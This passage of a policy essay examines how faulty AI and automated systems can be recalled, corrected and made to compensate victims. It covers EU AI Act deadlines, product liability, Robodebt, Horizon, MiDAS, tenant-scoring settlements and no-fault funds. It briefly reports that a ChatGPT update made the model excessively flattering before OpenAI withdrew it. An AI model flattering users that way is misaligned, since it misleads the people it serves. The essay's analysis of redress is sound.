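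National authorities can order the same measures and set a deadline, normally no more than 15 working days for a system that breaks the Act. They can also act against a system that complies with every rule but still presents a risk, an approach similar to that of American car recalls.

Providers must report a *serious incident* within 15 days of learning about it. The limit falls to 10 days if someone has died, and to two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. NHTSA's procedure is about physical safety, but here a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights also counts as a serious incident. A hiring system that illegally rejects women could therefore require a report even though it has injured nobody.

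The European Commission has separate powers over *general-purpose models*, such as the large language models behind chatbots. It can demand information, evaluate a model, and require the provider to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents and possible corrective measures without undue delay.

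The EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which would otherwise have applied from August.

| Duty or power | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Duties of providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
| The Commission's enforcement powers over those models | 2 August 2026 |
| Providers' duty to correct systems for listed uses such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 |
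| The same duty for AI in products that other safety laws already cover | 2 August 2028 |

The incident reports for high-risk systems depend on the same classification, so in practice they start on the later dates too. Until then, an authority that wants to correct a hiring system has to use other laws, such as the GDPR. The tenant score may not count as high-risk even in December 2027. The Act's list includes systems that assess creditworthiness but doesn't mention tenant screening, so the company could argue that its score predicts how someone will behave as a tenant, not whether they can repay a loan.

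### Compensation for defective software in Europe

The AI Act's corrective powers don't provide compensation for victims. The EU's new Product Liability Directive lets victims claim it by making manufacturers strictly liable for defective products. The directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, but excludes free and open-source software that isn't supplied commercially. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it applies only to products that reach the market after that date.

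Under the old rules, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it put the product on the market. That defence suited products that stay the same after sale better than AI models that change every month. Under the new directive, manufacturers can't use it if the defect comes from an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety, while the product is still within their control.

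Suppose a company learns in March that its home robot sometimes fails to recognise a crawling child, releases no update, and the robot injures a child in June. The company can't defend itself by saying that the robot met every standard when it left the factory. If it had offered an update in April and the owner had refused to install it, the company would have a much better defence. The directive doesn't itself oblige anyone to supply updates, but a company that withholds them risks having to pay compensation.

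It also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if the product obviously malfunctioned. Courts must also take recalls into account when they decide whether a product is defective. This helps victims, but a company may hesitate to file a recall that claimants will later cite against it, just as some developers avoid testing for fear of creating evidence.

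The directive covers death, injury, damage to property, and lost or corrupted data, with some exceptions for professional use. It doesn't cover purely financial loss or discrimination, so the rejected tenant could not use it to recover the $4,000 in extra costs.

The Commission had meant to help with claims like hers through a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which it proposed in 2022 for cases in which the victim still had to prove fault. The directive would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that the fault caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Victims of discrimination or financial loss therefore have to rely on each country's ordinary law and on more specific EU rules,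 such as those on equal treatment and data protection.

### Where recalls work badly

A recall requires a defect, and for many AI systems nobody has agreed on what a defect is. This is unclear even for driving. In the Austin incident on 12 January, five other vehicles also passed the bus, and Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers do this before deciding on the recall. The company also says that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). A car can be much safer than a human driver overall and still have a fault worth repairing. For a recall, the law requires only that the remaining risk be unreasonable.

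Traffic law forbids passing a stopped school bus, but no similar rule determines how often a chatbot may give bad medical advice or how many reliable tenants a score may reject. One false answer in 50 might be tolerable for recipes and disastrous for drug doses. Before ordering a recall, a regulator would have to set an error limit for the particular use, such as the 0.5% in the draft order for the tenant score. No U.S. agency has a general power to recall chatbots or tenant scores, so there is no regulator to set these limits.

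Variable outputs make it hard to verify that a remedy has worked. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation in 10,000, and its developer releases an update. A tester who holds 1,000 conversations and finds no dangerous advice has learned little, because the old version would have passed the same test about 90% of the time (0.9999^1,000). The tester would need about 30,000 conversations without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen at all. Focusing on the kinds of question that led to dangerous advice before would require fewer conversations, but might miss the same fault elsewhere.

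New versions of the software cause a related problem. Waymo's school-bus recall covered the software released from 20 August 2025 until the update in November. If a release in 2027 brought the fault back, NHTSA might have to open a new investigation. The court order for the tenant score, by contrast, applies to every version. A recall remedy could include a permanent simulation test, and the company couldn't release any later version that failed to stay stopped for a school bus in that test.

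The last difficulty is reaching every copy of the product. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for everyone. OpenAI did this in April 2025 without being ordered to, when it withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, days after releasing it. A recall of a downloadable (*open-weight*) model has the same limit as a deletion order, because the developer can't reach other people's copies. It can publish a corrected version, but some users may have downloaded the old one because nobody could change it later.

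A regulator could more realistically direct the recall of an open-weight model at the companies that use it. Under the AI Act, a company that builds a high-risk hiring system on a downloaded model is responsible for correcting that system, whatever the original developer does. Websites that host models could also warn everyone who downloads the faulty version. Neither measure would reach someone who runs a private copy to commit fraud, so the regulator would have to rely on criminal law and better protection for the likely victims.

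## Paying many victims and correcting the cause in one scheme

A recall repairs a product for everyone who uses it but doesn't pay the people it has already hurt, while many lawsuits pay those people without repairing the product. Australia, the Netherlands, Michigan and the United Kingdom have had to try to do both, after automated systems wrongly accused thousands of people of owing or stealing money.

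### Four public systems

Only the Dutch system used machine learning. Australia's Robodebt, which the government used between 2015 and 2019 to pursue people for overpaid social security, calculated debts by averaging their income. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the next six. The software would spread the A$26,000 evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, attributing A$1,000 to each of the 13 fortnights for which the person had correctly reported no income. The government would then demand the benefits back unless the person could prove otherwise. The Federal Court found in 2021 that the government had claimed at least A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of it.

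MiDAS, Michigan's unemployment-benefits system, could make a similar mistake by spreading a quarter's earnings evenly across its weeks. It sent questionnaires to online accounts that many people no longer used, and treated a failure to reply as a sign of fraud. The state later reviewed about 40,000 fraud findings that the software had made alone between 2013 and 2015, and found 85% were wrong. Of another 22,600 cases in which staff had played some part, 44% were wrong.

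Bugs in Horizon, the accounting software of the UK's state-owned Post Office, created false shortfalls in branch accounts. Between 1999 and 2015 the Post Office prosecuted 700 people over such shortfalls and held thousands of others responsible for them, according to the National Audit Office's *Government's compensation and financial recognition schemes* (2026).

The Dutch tax authority used a learning model to score applications for childcare benefits by their risk of error, based partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The riskiest applications went to an official. But officials also stopped payments in fraud investigations that didn't depend on the model. They demanded a whole year's benefits back over small mistakes such as a missing signature, under a rule that even a perfect model would not have changed.

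| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | MiDAS | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Averaging of yearly income | Machine learning to choose cases, then officials applying harsh rules | Fixed rules | Faulty accounting software |
| People harmed | About 433,000 | More than 40,000 parents recognised by 2025 | About 44,000 wrong fraud findings | More than 13,300 paid so far |
| Who found them | The government for refunds; victims had to register for the new compensation | Parents applied | The agency reviewed its old cases | Victims applied, many after a letter |
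| Payments | About A$750m in refunds, then A$112m and A$475m in compensation | At least €30,000 for most recognised parents | About $21m in refunds and a $20m settlement | More than £1.7bn |
| Timing | Refunds from 2020, some compensation not before mid-2028 | Mostly from 2021 | Settlement approved in 2024 | From 2021, still continuing |
| The system | Stopped | Model stopped in 2020 | Kept, without automatic fraud findings | Later versions still in use |

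In Michigan, correction came before compensation. A trade union and several benefit claimants sued in federal court, where states are generally immune from damages, so they asked for changes rather than money. Their 2017 settlement committed the agency to reviewing its old fraud findings. A separate lawsuit for money went to the Michigan Supreme Court twice and did not produce an approved settlement until 2024.

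The Post Office did things the other way round. It has kept using newer versions of Horizon and recently extended its contract with the supplier, Fujitsu, to March 2027, Nation.Cymru reports. It has also signed contracts for the replacement, according to its *All suppliers now in place for Horizon replacement programme*. The High Court found in 2019 that the version then in use was much more robust than earlier ones, which makes keeping Horizon for so long less reckless. Still, a branch manager who lost a house over a false shortfall might reasonably want the Post Office to stop using it.

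### Finding people and paying them

Robodebt allows a clear comparison between paying people automatically and asking them to come forward. The government refunded unlawful debts from its own records, so victims didn't have to prove anything. To get the new compensation, they had to register by March 2026, with late registrations allowed until May. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) warned that anyone who didn't register would get nothing.

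About 125,000 people registered, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). If most of the 433,000 were eligible, about 29% registered, although the government had written to group members by post, email, text message or online inbox. Some may have moved, and others may have distrusted messages from the agency that had invented their debt.

Letters worked better for Horizon, where the sums were much larger. The Horizon Shortfall Scheme, for people who weren't convicted, had received 4,267 eligible claims by the end of October 2024. The Post Office sent 19,700 letters that autumn and thousands more later, and by January 2026 it had 12,463 claims. The letters told people about a fixed payment of £75,000, which accounts for some of the increase. But that payment had been on offer since March 2024, and claims rose most sharply after the letters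 started.

The fixed payment was also faster. The National Audit Office found that in the Shortfall Scheme, a fixed payment took 95 working days on average and a full assessment took 247. In a separate scheme for people who had sued the Post Office as a group, the averages were 24 days for a fixed payment and 147 for a full assessment, counted from when the claimant had supplied all the evidence. Counted from registration, they were 224 and 521 days, so collecting the evidence took longer than assessing it.

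A fixed payment can be far too low for some victims. Fully assessed claims in the group-lawsuit scheme averaged £724,262, almost ten times the fixed sum of £75,000. People with large losses had the most reason to refuse the fixed sum, so the gap exaggerates what a typical person gave up by accepting it. Some people with large losses may still have accepted it because they were old, ill or couldn't face another year of forms. After a public inquiry, the government agreed to let claimants in two of the schemes return to the fixed sum within three months of their first assessed offer, which makes asking for an assessment less risky.

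By 31 July 2026 the Horizon schemes had paid £1,666 million, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026). Lloyd (2026) reports in *Post Office scandal* that the total had passed £1.7 billion by late October, with 87% of claims settled. The government has announced an investigation into software that the Post Office used before Horizon.

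Running the schemes had cost £126.1 million in legal fees by June 2026, about 8% of the money paid to victims. The government had spent another £56.5 million on victims' lawyers and experts, bringing the total to about 11%. These figures come from the department's *Post Office Horizon redress legal costs data as of 30 June 2026* (2026) and appear to exclude civil servants' pay. The legal fees for running a scheme depended heavily on how it paid victims. They came to 26% of payments in the older scheme for people with overturned convictions, which began by negotiating each loss, and 1% in its successor, which offered £600,000 from the start.

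According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the Robodebt settlement allows up to A$60 million for administration, or almost 13% of the A$475 million. Registered victims can choose a fixed payment, due between October 2026 and March 2027, or an individual assessment, with payments that should start in mid-2028. The average payment will be about A$3,800, so assessing some claims could easily cost more than the claimants receive.

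The Public Accounts Committee, Parliament's spending watchdog, surveyed people who had used British government compensation schemes, including those for Horizon. In its report *Government compensation schemes* (2026), 76% of respondents called the process distressing or retraumatising, and 53% said the evidence they had to provide was unreasonable or too hard to get. People with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond, but the committee also found that schemes sometimes demanded evidence that the body running them already held.

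### Private settlements

SafeRent's settlement restricts its tenant score for five years but doesn't repair it, and SafeRent can still score applicants who don't have housing vouchers. About $1.2 million of the roughly $2.3 million settlement was for the tenants, and $1.1 million was for their lawyers' fees and costs.

Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors is much larger but changes the product less. The company had downloaded millions of books from two pirate libraries. In 2025 a judge held that training its models on books was fair use, but that this didn't excuse building a permanent library from pirated copies. The settlement pays about $3,000, before legal fees, for each of roughly 480,000 books. It received final approval in July 2026, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, November 2026).

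The settlement required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files and any copies made from them, except those it had a legal duty to preserve. Anthropic didn't have to delete, retrain or restrict any model, because the judge had found only the pirated library unlawful. The settlement covers only past conduct and gives Anthropic no licence for future training, and authors can still sue over what its models write.

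Finding the victims was fairly easy because the lawyers could match the pirate libraries' catalogues against copyright records and publish a searchable list, so victims didn't have to remember being harmed.

Several families have asked courts to order changes to chatbots. In the lawsuit against OpenAI described earlier, Adam Raine's parents want age checks, parental controls, an automatic end to conversations about self-harm methods, and regular audits by an independent monitor. In Texas, two families asked a court to take Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, offline until its maker fixed it.

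In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle that case and others, including the one brought by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had died by suicide. They didn't disclose the terms, so the public can't tell whether the families obtained any binding change to the product. Character.AI had already barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025. The lawsuits probably helped bring that about, but unless the settlement includes the restriction, the company can lift it without breaching its agreement with the families.

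### Why claimants trade a repair for cash

Suppose a small tenant-scoring company made 50,000 decisions last year and wrongly rejected 4% of the applicants, or 2,000 people, who lost $1,500 each on average. Repairing the fault costs $1 million. Without the repair, the company will do another $3 million of harm next year, mostly to different people.

The company offers last year's victims either $2 million and the repair, or $2.5 million and no repair. The second offer saves the company $500,000. If the lawyers take a third, they get $167,000 more under the second offer, and each victim gets about $167 more.

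If a victim cares only about money and has a 5% chance of being wrongly rejected again, the repair is worth $75 to her, so she takes the $167 instead. Everyone else involved in the decision does the same. Next year's applicants lose $3 million because they have no say in it.

Real claimants are often less selfish than this. Bereaved parents in particular may care more about other people's children than about the money. But they may also have funeral bills and years of litigation ahead of them, and their lawyer has to tell them about every settlement offer.

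American law can make it harder for victims to insist that a system be corrected. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), the Supreme Court held that a man whom police had choked couldn't seek an injunction against chokeholds in federal court, because he couldn't show that police were likely to choke him again. He could still seek damages. A tenant who will soon apply for another apartment can meet this requirement more easily than a parent whose child has died, because the tenant may face the same harm again.

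Litigation funding adds to the pressure for cash, because funders take their return from the money recovered and a software update doesn't provide any. The 555 people who sued the Post Office as a group settled in 2019 for £42.75 million plus legal costs, and most of the settlement went to the company that had funded the case. The government later created a new compensation scheme for them, partly for that reason.

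### Who can insist on the repair?

Public enforcers can seek changes to a system to protect people it hasn't harmed yet, and they don't need a share of the victims' compensation to cover their costs. The TransUnion settlement combined compensation with new procedures partly because two agencies negotiated it. But agencies have limited staff, and their priorities change with the government. A useful compromise would be to notify the relevant agency or state attorney general of any private settlement about a system still in use, and give them 60 days to object if the settlement drops a repair that the claimants had asked for. American law already requires defendants to notify officials of proposed class settlements in federal court, but not of individual settlements.

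A federal judge must approve a class settlement and can do so only after finding it fair, reasonable and adequate for members of the class. Next year's applicants usually aren't members, so the $2.5 million offer could easily pass that test even if it did nothing to protect them.

The Supreme Court faced a related conflict in *Amchem Products v. Windsor* (1997), which concerned an asbestos settlement. People who were already ill wanted generous payments immediately, while people who had been exposed but were still healthy needed some of the money kept for later. The Court held that the same representatives couldn't act for both. By the same reasoning, a judge could require a separate group, with its own lawyer, for people the model will score in the future. That lawyer's fee should depend on the repair, or the lawyer would have the same reason to give the repair up.

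Judges could also refuse to keep the corrective terms secret. Florida has a law against court orders and private agreements that conceal a public hazard, although it is unclear how far it would apply to a chatbot's design. The company could publish whether it promised a repair, and by when, without revealing what a grieving family received.

**Representative actions** let an organisation sue on behalf of a group. Under an EU directive that has applied since June 2023, approved consumer bodies can seek an order to stop an unlawful practice. To get one, they don't need victims to agree to take part or proof that anyone lost money. They can also seek compensation. The AI Act is one of the laws they can enforce this way. An organisation that will still exist in ten years has more reason than one tenant to care about the next version of the model. But it needs money to bring cases, and a settlement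 can pay its costs, so its interests don't fully match those of future users either. The directive requires courts to check for conflicts of interest when an outside funder pays for the case.

**Ombudsmen** investigate complaints for free, and some can examine the system behind them. Their record in these scandals is discouraging. In 2017 the Dutch National Ombudsman recommended compensation for 232 families whose childcare benefits the tax authority had stopped, but the government didn't set up its wider compensation programme until 2020. The Australian ombudsman investigated Robodebt, also in 2017, and concentrated on how the government communicated with people. A royal commission later found that officials had acted to mislead the ombudsman about whether the scheme was legal.

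An ombudsman who can only make recommendations depends on the goodwill of the body under investigation. The UK's financial regulator can order firms to review their past business and pay customers who lost money, including people who never complained. It used this power for former steelworkers who had received bad pension advice. An ombudsman for automated decisions could be given a similar power, which would also need to cover the logs and the model. If a fault harmed 2,000 people and only 20 complained, the ombudsman could then order the company to search for the other 1,980 and repair the fault.

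### A scheme for the tenant score

The small tenant-scoring company has an advantage that the Post Office lacked. It can rerun its old decisions, whereas nobody can reliably reconstruct what was in a branch's till in 2003. A scheme could work like this:

1. The judge orders the company to preserve its logs and a copy of the faulty model as soon as the case begins.
2. The company repairs the model so that it ignores dismissed eviction cases, and changes nothing else. Otherwise, unrelated changes would affect who gets paid.
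3. An administrator whom the company didn't choose reruns all 50,000 decisions. Results that change from reject to accept identify the 2,000 victims. If any change the other way, those people keep their apartments.
4. The administrator traces the victims from their applications and sends each a $1,500 payment with a short explanation. There is no claim form, only a check that the money is going to the right person.
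5. Anyone who lost more can ask for an individual assessment without giving up the $1,500.
6. The company tells every landlord who still holds an old score to delete it.

The standard payment is $1,500, although the tenant in the original example lost $4,000, because the rerun shows who would have passed but not who would have got the apartment. If landlords rent to three in eight of the applicants who pass, the average loss is 3/8 × $4,000 = $1,500. The scheme therefore pays some people who lost nothing and underpays others. If 200 people prove losses of $4,000, paying each of them the remaining $2,500 adds $500,000, which seems a reasonable price for not investigating the other 1,800.

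The table compares this automatic scheme with one in which victims have to claim. The illustrative running costs are $400 to assess each claim, or $150,000 for the whole automatic scheme, which leaves out individual assessments.

| | Claim form, 10% claim | Automatic, 85% traced | Automatic, everyone traced |
|---|---|---|---|
| People paid | 200 | 1,700 | 2,000 |
| Total payments | $300,000 | $2.55m | $3m |
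| Victims who get nothing | 1,800 | 300 | 0 |
| Running cost | $80,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Running cost as a share of payments | 27% | 6% | 5% |

At a 10% claim rate, the company keeps $2.7 million that it owes. It would rather pay $300,000 a year than spend $1 million on a repair that takes more than three years to pay for itself. The automatic scheme removes that incentive. The company also shouldn't get back the $450,000 it owes to the 300 people the administrator can't trace, because that would give it a reason to keep poor contact details. The money could fund further searches for a few years, and whatever is left could go to a housing charity.

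The rerun finds only victims of the known fault. Suppose the company made 10,000 rejections and 8,000 still stand after the rerun. The administrator checks a random 400 of these by hand and finds four that are wrong for other reasons. That suggests about 80 more victims among the 8,000, but the sample is so small that the true number could be from about 20 to 200.

Each confirmed error should lead to a search for others like it. Say one of the four applicants was rejected over a stranger's eviction because the software matched court records only by name and year of birth. The company searches its logs for every match made this way, checks the 600 it finds against full dates of birth, and learns that 90 are wrong. It pays those 90 people $135,000 in total and corrects the matching rule. It also adds the 90 cases to the tests that every new version must pass before release, which should catch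 the same mistake if it returns.

If the company has deleted its logs, the administrator could start from public court records and write to everyone with a dismissed case. This would be slower, and people would have to say whether they had applied through one of the company's landlords. The judge could resolve any doubt in the applicant's favour, so that companies can't easily avoid liability by deleting logs.

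The method suits systems that make separate decisions with a checkable answer. Robodebt would have been ideal, because the government knew whose income it had averaged. Chatbots are much harder, because nobody can find out what a teenager would have done by rerunning months of conversation on a safer model. An administrator could search stored conversations for similar failures, but that means reading very private messages, so it would need strict limits and probably the users' consent. A scheme for chatbot harms would have to rely more on individual claims, and the duty to fix the chatbot would have to be separate, so that no claimant could agree to drop it in return for payment.

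### Funds that pay without proof of fault

A *no-fault fund* pays victims without requiring proof that anyone was careless. New Zealand has compensated people for accidental injuries this way since 1974, and in return they usually can't sue for compensation. The United States funds compensation for vaccine injuries with a tax on each dose of 75 cents for every disease it prevents. A no-fault fund could help people whom ordinary liability can't, such as someone defrauded with a cloned voice when nobody can tell which model produced it.

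However, a shared fund may give each company too little reason to reduce the harm it does. Suppose 20 tenant-scoring companies share the fund's costs equally. If the company with the faulty model spends $1 million to repair it, the fund pays out $3 million less a year, but that company's share falls by only $150,000. It would take almost seven years to recover the cost of the repair.

The fund could instead charge each company for a share *s* of the harm its own system does. If the company looks only one year ahead, it makes the repair when

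s × $3 million > $1 million

so the fund has to charge it for more than a third of the harm. Many employers already pay for workplace injury insurance on a similar principle, with higher premiums after more injuries. That gives them a reason to prevent injuries, but also to dispute claims. An AI company could similarly hide errors to keep its contributions down, so the fund should calculate them from its own random samples of decisions and not from the number of errors the company admits.

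Contributions could also depend on repair. The fund might charge the company $250,000 for each month that the fault remains, and stop when an independent test shows that it is gone. This would work well for known faults. But if the fund also cancelled what the company owed for earlier victims once it made the repair, the company could release a product carelessly, wait for complaints and then fix it at no extra cost. Any discount should therefore apply only to future contributions.

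In the Horizon case, taxpayers are paying the compensation because the Post Office couldn't afford it. Fujitsu has accepted a moral obligation to contribute, but in June 2026 a committee of MPs was still urging it to make an interim payment, according to the Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*. A government guarantee is good for victims, who shouldn't have to wait while companies argue over who pays. The government should still recover the money afterwards from whoever could have prevented the harm.
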